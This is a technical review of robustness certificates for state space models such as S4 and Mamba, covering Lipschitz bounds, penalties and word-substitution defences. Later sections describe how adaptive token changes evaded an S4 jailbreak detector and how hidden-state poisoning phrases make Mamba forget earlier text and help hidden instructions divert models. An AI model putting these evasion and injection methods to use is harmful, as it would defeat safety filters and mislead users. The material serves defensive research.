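At $\alpha=0.1$, the guaranteed bound of 10 is about nine times the observed Lipschitz constant. A bound imposed by construction is only an upper limit, so certifying the trained model again can give a tighter one. With the weights fixed, the layer conditions are linear in the remaining matrices and in $\rho^2$, so a semidefinite program can find the smallest $\rho$ that satisfies them.

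The errors are less informative about the metric than they seem, because LipKernel also passes a metric between layers. Longer memory cannot explain the whole difference either, because at $\alpha=0.1$ an input from five steps ago has a weight of only 0.00001, and even the smallest LipKernel network covers the five most recent inputs. No experiment compares LipSSM with the same model under a separate limit on each layer. The LipSSM networks had only 50 parameters, yet they took about 100 minutes to train, compared with 10 for LipKernel, and ran roughly ten times slower.

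### What a penalty achieved in Mamba

All of these constructions use fixed weights in the recurrence, so they do not cover selective models, where the input changes the transition. Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, use a penalty instead. At each token, they read the matrices $F$, $G$, $C$ and $D$ from the Mamba update

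$$h_{k+1}=Fh_k+Gu_k,\qquad y_k=Ch_{k+1}+Du_k,$$

and check an energy balance. The stored energy $\tfrac12h^\top Ph$ may rise in one step by at most $u_k^\top y_k-\beta\lVert h_k\rVert^2$. Control theorists call a system with such a balance passive. The balance holds for all $h_k$ and $u_k$ exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The penalty is the average over tokens of that matrix's largest eigenvalue, counting negative values as zero.

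They applied it to a forecaster that mixes a Mamba branch with an attention branch, on seven datasets and four forecast horizons. They then corrupted the test inputs with noise, spikes, missing blocks, amplitude shifts or a repeated last value.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean violation, clean inputs | 0.0358 | 0.0029 |
| Largest eigenvalue, clean inputs | 2.60 | 1.90 |
| Forecast error, clean inputs | 0.38580 | 0.38582 |
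| Mean violation, corrupted inputs | 0.02345 | 0.00512 |
| Mean of the largest state norms, corrupted inputs | 0.26651 | 0.25588 |
| Forecast error, corrupted inputs | 0.70808 | 0.70809 |

The mean violation under corruption fell by 78 per cent, although the paper reports about 60 per cent. The state norm fell by 4.0 per cent, compared with the reported 3.4. Both differences might arise because the paper averaged the percentages from individual experiments. The largest eigenvalue stayed well above zero, so the penalty did not establish the property it encouraged, as Zubić and Scaramuzza acknowledge.

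The forecast error under corruption did not improve. The paper suggests that the rest of the network, with its normalisation, residual connections and routing, absorbs much of the effect. The router gave the Mamba branch an average weight of only about 0.31. The paper also notes that the training data included no corrupted inputs.

The internal measure may fail to carry over to the output for more basic reasons. Halving every hidden state and doubling the readout leaves the model's output unchanged, so a smaller state norm alone is not evidence of robustness. Passivity does not limit gain. The map $y=1000u$ is passive, since $u^\top y$ is never negative, but it multiplies every perturbation by 1,000. The energy balance also describes a single run, whereas a Lipschitz bound must compare two runs whose transitions may differ.

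The experiment's corruptions were not chosen to maximise the error, so the penalty might have changed the worst-case error without changing these averages. A gradient attack on both models would test this.

### The price in memory and accuracy

For a single cell, we can calculate what we lose by making the bound smaller. Let $h_t=a\,h_{t-1}+b\,x_t$, and define memory as the number of steps until an input's effect falls to a tenth of its initial size. The third column is for an input factor of $b=1$ and input changes of up to 0.01 at every step. The last column shows the largest $b$ that keeps the long-run gain at 1.

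| $a$ | Memory in steps | Limit of the state gap for $b=1$ | Largest $b$ for a gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 | 10 | 0.001 |

With a fixed input factor, the state gap and the memory grow almost in proportion, so a designer who enforces a tighter bound through faster decay also shortens the memory. Reducing the limit on the gap from 1 to 0.1 cuts the memory from 230 steps to 22.

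The alternative is to keep $a$ near 1 and reduce $b$. A prescribed gain allows this because it limits the combined effect of the input factor, the memory and the readout. *L2RU* starts training with eigenvalues close to 1 in magnitude so that early inputs do not fade quickly. However, each input then moves the state less. At $a=0.99$ and a gain of 1, an input of size 1 moves the state by only 0.01. Such a cell can track a slow average over hundreds of steps, but it can hardly record a single important event. Amplifying the readout by 100 would compensate for the smaller change in the state, but it would also raise the gain to 100.

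Some tasks cannot be learned accurately under a small bound. If the correct output changes by $10d$ between two inputs that are $d$ apart, and the model's output can change by at most $5d$, the errors at the two inputs add up to at least $5d$, so at least one of them is $2.5d$ or more, however long the model trains. The LipSSM target with $\alpha=0.9$ comes arbitrarily close to this case for small inputs if the prescribed bound is 5 instead of 10. It helps to estimate how quickly the correct output changes with the input before choosing a bound.

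A classifier with a small Lipschitz constant also needs a margin that is large relative to that constant. Dividing all scores by 10 shrinks both equally, so the certified radius doesn't change. Brau and colleagues therefore recommend a training loss that is positive whenever the correct class leads by less than $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant and $\varepsilon$ is the desired radius. For $L=1$ and a radius of 0.2, the loss stays positive until the lead reaches about 0.28.

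### When each approach is worth its cost

A guarantee by construction makes the most sense for a controller, where an unstable loop can do damage during training and the small-gain theorem gives the required bound. If the sequences are short and the hidden state needs nonlinear dynamics, a recurrent equilibrium network is a good choice. The version that avoids solving an equation fitted the data about as well as the full one. For long sequences, *L2RU* or the design by Zakwan and colleagues is more practical. LipSSM is attractive when several layers have to share a tight limit, but its advantage has not been tested at realistic sizes.

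Projection suits constraints that take little computation to restore exactly, such as a cap on each decay rate or on a row sum. For a full matrix, the last correction before deployment has to be either exact or stricter than necessary.

A penalty is the easiest option to add to an existing architecture, and for Mamba it barely reduced accuracy. It is worth using if it lowers a quantity that appears in the later certificate. In Humphries and Midgley's bound, the gate and the output projection contribute the most slack, so penalizing the weights behind those stages would be a more direct way to try to tighten the bound than penalizing the energy balance of the scan. Nobody has reported such an experiment, and the trained model would still need its own certificate.

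## What certificates say about attacks seen in practice

An attack can succeed against a certified model if it uses a perturbation outside the certified set. It can also succeed if the harm doesn't come from a large state gap, since limiting that gap won't prevent it. A model with a useless certificate can still withstand every attack anyone tries, because the bound may be loose enough to allow state changes that no permitted perturbation can cause.

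A few measurements can tell these causes apart:

| Cause | What to measure | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Loose bound | a strong attack and a local bound, both inside the certified set | even the local bound is far below the certificate |
| Attack outside the set | distance between the original and attacked inputs, in the certificate's norm | the distance exceeds the certified radius, or the inputs differ in length |
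| Harm without a large gap | state gap between two runs that read different documents and then the same text, with and without the attack | the attack makes the gap smaller |

An attack's distance from the original input is the easiest thing to check against a certificate. Suppose the certificate guarantees that the label stays the same within a radius of 0.2, and an attack changes the label at distance 0.5. The two results are consistent because the attack lies outside the certified radius. A tighter proof could not raise that radius above 0.5 for the same model, so stopping this attack requires a different model.

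A certificate can be uninformative about an attack for more than one reason at once. Humphries and Midgley's data-free bounds are very loose around real market data. They also don't cover a trader who places an extra order, because the extra event shifts every later event by one position.

### A changed token is a jump

A language model looks up each token's embedding in a table, so text can only produce the vectors in that table. If the certified radius is smaller than the distance from each token's embedding to its nearest neighbour, the original is the only text in the certified set. The certificate then covers small numerical changes to the embeddings, such as rounding, but no edits to the text.

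A classifier with a score of 2, a threshold at zero and a Lipschitz constant of 10 in the Euclidean norm over the whole sequence has a certified radius of $2/10=0.2$. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) treats up to eight nearest neighbours of a word as its synonyms if they lie within Euclidean distance 0.5 in GloVe, a public set of word vectors with 300 coordinates. Replacing one word at distance 0.5 moves the sequence by 2.5 times the certified radius. Replacing 20 words, each at that distance, moves it by $0.5\sqrt{20}\approx2.24$, so the Lipschitz constant would have to be below 0.9 for the certificate to cover this.

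The same replacement must move at least one coordinate by at least $0.5/\sqrt{300}\approx0.029$. A per-coordinate radius of 0.0001 would therefore have to be almost 300 times larger to contain any such replacement, and 5,000 times larger to be sure of containing them all. A box with a radius of 0.5 also contains vectors up to 8.7 away from the original word in Euclidean distance, which may include words that should change the label.

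Thapliyal compared radii with text edits for a small linear classifier of toxic comments, which has its own embeddings. The contraction penalty raised the certified share to 59 per cent at a radius of 0.0001, but that radius is well below the average distance between a word and its misspelling. The closest synonym pairs are about 0.001 apart. At that radius, the certified share is 26 per cent with the penalty and 0.3 per cent without it. At 0.002, it is 13 per cent with the penalty and zero without it. Thapliyal notes that the comparison is rough because the certificate covers changes to every position at once, while a typo changes only one.

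Inserting a word is worse than replacing one because it shifts every later word by one position. Changing "the plot never recovers" to "the plot almost never recovers" changes the third and fourth words and adds a fifth. A position-by-position comparison therefore treats one insertion near the start of a long text as a replacement of nearly every word.

For a single contracting layer, we can bound the effect of an inserted word by lining up the two runs after it, so that both read the same words but start from different hidden states. If the transition constant is 0.9 and the states start at most 2 apart, the gap is at most about 0.24 after 20 more words and 0.00005 after 100. This holds however far the inserted word's embedding is from the others. It also means the word has almost no effect on the hidden state after 100 steps, which is a problem if the word mattered.

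### Certificates for word substitution

A certificate for text can replace the ball with a finite list of allowed substitutes. With eight synonyms for each of 20 words, there are $9^{20}$ possible sentences, about $10^{19}$, which is too many to test. For a linear classifier such as Thapliyal's, the exact worst case can be found by checking only the 160 synonyms. The score is a sum of one contribution per position, so the worst sentence uses the word with the lowest contribution at each position.

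Nonlinear models need a relaxation. One approach draws the smallest box around the vectors of a word and its synonyms and propagates it through the network with interval arithmetic. Bouri and Saoud describe such methods as slow and overly conservative. They also point out that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. An attack that uses a word outside this list is not covered by the certificate.

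Their own method uses a growth bound matrix, which limits the effect of each input coordinate on each output coordinate separately. For a function $F$, it is a matrix $M$ with

$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right|\le M_{ij}$$

for every input $x$ in the stated set. If the set contains the line between $x$ and $x+\delta$, the mean value theorem gives

$$|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)|\le\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

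This can be much tighter than a single Lipschitz constant. Suppose an output's row is $(0.1,\,10)$ and a replacement moves the two coordinates by 0.5 and 0.01. The matrix limits the change in the output to $0.05+0.1=0.15$. The sup-norm Lipschitz constant is the row sum, 10.1, and multiplying it by the larger movement, 0.5, gives a limit of 5.05.

Bouri and Saoud wrongly claim in an appendix that the largest single entry of $M$ is a sup-norm Lipschitz constant. For $F(x)=x_1+x_2$, every entry is 1, but moving both inputs by 0.1 moves the output by 0.2. With 300 coordinates, the claimed constant can be too small by a factor of up to 300. The inequality with the full matrix is correct.

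They derive the matrix for three kinds of model.

The convolutional network slides filters over the text, applies ReLU and keeps each filter's largest response. Neither ReLU nor taking the maximum amplifies a change, so the entries of $M$ come directly from the filter weights. The bound covers the whole text.

For a long short-term memory network, the function takes one word vector and the hidden and cell vectors carried over from the previous step, and returns the new hidden vector. Intervals for the gates give intervals for the slopes of the sigmoid and tanh. Combining these intervals gives a bound on each derivative of the function.

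One step of S4 is linear, so the matrix is exact. Its entries are the absolute values of $CB+D$ for the current word and of $CA$ for the previous hidden state, in the notation of the fixed state space model.

For the two recurrent models, the matrix covers a single step. Earlier words affect that step through the previous hidden state, but the method doesn't bound how far that state has already moved. In an S4 cell with $B=1$, $C=0.1$, $D=0$ and $A=0.5$, the entries of $M$ sum to 0.15 and the gain over a long sequence is 0.2. Raising $A$ to 0.999 increases the sum only to 0.2 but the gain to 100. A certificate for a whole text would have to track the change through all the steps, as the impulse response does for a linear model.

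In training, Bouri and Saoud add the sum of the matrix entries to the loss. They then attack 1,000 test examples by substituting words. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of a long short-term memory network that reads film reviews in both directions:

| Training | No attack | PWWS attack | Genetic attack | Particle swarm attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Interval bounds | 77.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
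| Adversarial, over synonym regions | 84.3 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| Growth bound matrix | 89.6 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 84.3 |

The penalty roughly halved the sum of the entries, from 96.5 to 45.3, and did not reduce accuracy on unchanged reviews. An epoch took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval training. S4 remained much more vulnerable even with the penalty, with an accuracy of 49.4 per cent under the PWWS attack and 42.6 per cent under the particle swarm attack.

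The paper's introduction claims 84.3 per cent "certified robust accuracy" on these reviews, 16.7 points above interval training. Both numbers match the particle swarm column of the table, where interval training scores 67.6 per cent, but that column measures accuracy under only one attack. The paper gives no accuracy computed from the certificate, so the certified share could be far lower, or even zero. The network's worst-case accuracy on the attacked reviews can be no higher than its lowest result, 76.8 per cent.

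### A detector that passes a static test

Thapliyal also built a larger detector that reads a prompt's token embeddings and flags attempts to get harmful answers from a language model. It has two S4 layers, about 54,000 parameters and the same kind of contraction penalty as the toxicity classifier. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, it detected every request in all six fixed attack formats. On two other collections it detected 517 of 520 and 395 of 400.

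The perfect score is weaker evidence than the other two. The training data included 100 requests from JailbreakBench, which has only 100, so the detector had apparently seen the test requests in training. The detector also flagged 56 per cent of harmless prompts on sensitive topics such as security and medicine. A higher threshold reduced that rate to 1 per cent while keeping 99 per cent of the detections.

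The result reversed for direct requests when the attacker could adapt. After small token changes, 28 of 30 direct requests escaped detection when the attacker could see only the detector's score, and all 30 escaped when the attacker had the detector's weights. Neither attack succeeded on requests wrapped in a longer template. These rates count every altered prompt that the detector no longer flagged, some of which may have stopped asking for anything harmful.

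No certificate covers this detector, so the attacks don't contradict one. Thapliyal's interval calculation applies only to the small linear classifier, as Thapliyal acknowledges, although the paper's abstract presents formal certification as the detector's main contribution. The contraction penalty may have had no effect, since it acts only on transitions above 1. If the decay rates are positive, as is usual for S4 layers of this type, every transition is below 1 from the start.

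A separate test shows that results within a small ball around a prompt's embeddings reveal little about token changes. Thapliyal ran a gradient attack that could move the embeddings of a whole prompt by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. Over 20 direct requests, the average score fell from 3.681 to 3.675, and no label changed. At that rate, reaching the threshold of zero would take a distance of about 300. Changing a few tokens was enough to reach it, so either the token embeddings are very far apart, the score falls much faster outside the ball, or the gradient attack was weak.

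A much simpler classifier, logistic regression on averaged embeddings with no recurrence, separated harmful from harmless prompts better than the S4 detector. It ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one on all three collections. The S4 detector ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one in 99, 98 and 95 per cent of cases.

The simple classifier is easier to certify than the S4 detector, though Thapliyal argues that the S4 detector is still worthwhile because the simple classifier cannot be certified. The simple classifier's score is $w^\top\bar u+b$, where $\bar u$ is the average embedding. If every coordinate of every token can move by up to $\delta$, the largest possible change in the score is exactly $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w$. Dividing the absolute score by that sum gives the exact radius.

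The simple classifier also has an exact certificate for token changes. Replacing a token $u_t$ with $v$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens changes the score by $w^\top(v-u_t)/n$. To find the worst effect of three replacements, one computes the largest possible drop at each position and adds the three largest. Anyone with the classifier's weights can calculate this worst case instead of searching for it. There is no published test of how the classifier fares against adaptive attacks, and it might do badly.

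### When a small state gap is the harm

The attacks discussed above move a model's output too far. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) instead study attacks that make a model lose information it has already read. They placed one research abstract at the start of a prompt, followed by a short phrase and six unrelated abstracts. The model then had to answer true-or-false questions about the first abstract. They used 120 abstracts with two questions each, and compared seven phrases with a prompt that had no such phrase.

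The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, so a score of 0.2 means 60 per cent correct. Pythia is a control because it matches Mamba in size and training data. SmolLM3 is a stronger Transformer, and Jamba combines Mamba and attention layers.

| Model | No phrase | Average over seven phrases | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
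| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Jamba, 52 billion | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |

Mamba's accuracy fell from about 62 to 55 per cent. The relative loss in its score was much larger, at 62 per cent, because it was not far above guessing to begin with. Five of the seven phrases lowered accuracy significantly, by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. Pythia is a poor control because it had almost no score to lose. SmolLM3 had a higher score and kept it, but it also had instruction training, which Mamba lacked. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no comparable Mamba model with such training, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training.

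Following an instruction to forget explains at most part of Mamba's drop in score. In a larger test, a phrase that asked for nothing to be forgotten lowered its score by 5.4 points, and a matching phrase about deletion lowered it by 7.5. A reminder naming the abstract to remember, placed before the question, raised Mamba's average score under attack from 0.091 to 0.165. Mamba-2 showed no consistent loss from the seven phrases, but other phrases reduced its performance to chance.

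Jamba resisted the phrases in this test but did worse in another, in which Le Mercier and colleagues measured how often an instruction hidden in a text diverted the model from its task. Adding similar phrases raised the success rate on Jamba from 49 to 74 per cent. Of two Llama models, which are pure Transformers, the rate rose from 40 to 51 per cent on one and fell from 27 to 17 per cent on the other. They attribute Jamba's larger increase to corrupted hidden states, but they did not measure those states, and the models also differ in their training.

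Their mathematical explanation uses the same inequality as a contraction certificate. If every token in a phrase has a transition norm of at most $\rho<1$, then after $L$ tokens at most $\rho^L$ of the earlier hidden state remains. With $\rho=0.5$, six tokens leave at most 1.6 per cent. In the basic bound, this factor proved that the gap between two runs fades. Here the two runs process different documents, so once the gap fades, the hidden state no longer shows which document the model processed.

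For example, suppose two documents leave a single selective cell with $\lambda=1$ in states 0.8 and $-0.8$. If the cell then reads the same 100 tokens after each document with step size 0.01, the gap between the states shrinks from 1.6 to 0.59. If it instead reads the same six tokens after each with step size 1, the gap shrinks to 0.004. Any upper bound on the gap still holds after those six tokens, by a wider margin than before, so even a certificate that covered inserted phrases would not flag them.

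It is less clear how much of Mamba's failure this explains. In the first block every transition is below 1 for every token, so ordinary text also erases the state, but more slowly. Le Mercier and colleagues found six-token sequences after which the first block's state pointed in almost the same direction whether or not the model had read a document (cosine similarity 0.997). But most of the sequences that had this effect on the state most strongly harmed the answers less than the plain phrases did, so something in the later blocks must matter too. In blocks 28 to 37, the size of the output just after the phrase correlated closely with the loss of accuracy. The group built a detector from such signals and reports F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 99.3 per cent on job applications and 91.6 per cent on unfamiliar kinds of phrase.

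A certificate against forgetting would need a lower bound on the gap. This is easy to find for one cell in the first block, because once both runs read the same tokens, each step multiplies the gap by exactly $e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}$. If the step size never exceeds $\Delta_{\text{hi}}$, at least $e^{-\lambda\Delta_{\text{hi}}L}$ of the gap remains after $L$ tokens. With $\Delta_{\text{hi}}=0.1$, six tokens leave at least 55 per cent of the gap in a cell with $\lambda=1$, but may leave only 0.004 per cent in one with $\lambda=17$. A ceiling on the step size would therefore stop a short phrase from erasing the slow cells, but it would not prove that the later layers can still use what those cells hold.

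### What failed attacks leave open

The first experiments on attacks against state space models used images. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) fed pictures to five models one pixel at a time and trained them on attacked examples. The models were S4, two of its variants, Mamba, and Mega, which adds attention to a simple recurrence. After ordinary training, all five had below 1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks.

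Adversarial training raised this to about 29 to 33 per cent for the four models without attention, but lowered their accuracy on unchanged images by 11 to 16 percentage points. Mega did best, reaching 37.5 per cent with one training method. With another, its accuracy against the training attack peaked at 40.5 per cent and fell to 30.7 per cent by the end of training. Adding a small layer that rescales the output of the recurrence gave one S4 variant 37.6 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, without that decline.

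Under a zero-order hold, Mamba's input factor is close to $B\Delta$ for short steps, so it goes to zero as the step size $\Delta$ does. Qi and colleagues also argued that Mamba's error can explode, because they thought this factor grows without limit as $\Delta$ approaches zero. The formula they used divides by $\Delta$ and multiplies by it again, but they considered only the division. They did measure a more than 40-fold increase in relative error across Mamba's recurrent part after one kind of training, so a large amplification is possible, but this formula doesn't explain it.

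Later work moved from images to text and from attacks towards proofs. In 2025, Bouri and Saoud tested S4 on word substitution, which they believe was the first such study. In 2026, Le Mercier and colleagues studied memory in language models, and Humphries and Midgley proved a finite bound for a selective block at every sequence length. This rules out the supposed explosion for the blocks the proof covers.

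The 2024 study's results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, are also a good argument for certificates. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3. After one form of adversarial training, all five models classified more than 99.8 per cent of the test images correctly under the attack used in training, but less than 1 per cent under AutoAttack with the same limit. S4 classified 53 per cent of the unchanged images correctly and 99.9 per cent of those altered by the training attack, so it had probably learned to recognise that attack's pattern.

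Five models trained with a second method looked just as good at first, with at least 98 per cent accuracy under the usual attack. AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to between 11 and 89 per cent. Testing with the usual attack, even on more images, would not have shown which models were more robust.

A valid certificate for one of those images would have ruled out AutoAttack and every other attack within the same limit, including attacks not yet invented. No number of failed attacks can do this, because each one rules out only the perturbations it tried. The guarantee is most useful when the certified set matches the perturbations that can occur in practice. If a water-level sensor is never off by more than 0.01, a certificate with a per-step radius of 0.01 covers every sequence of errors the sensor can produce. For text, the set has to consist of edits, and it has to include phrase insertions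 if an attacker can make them.
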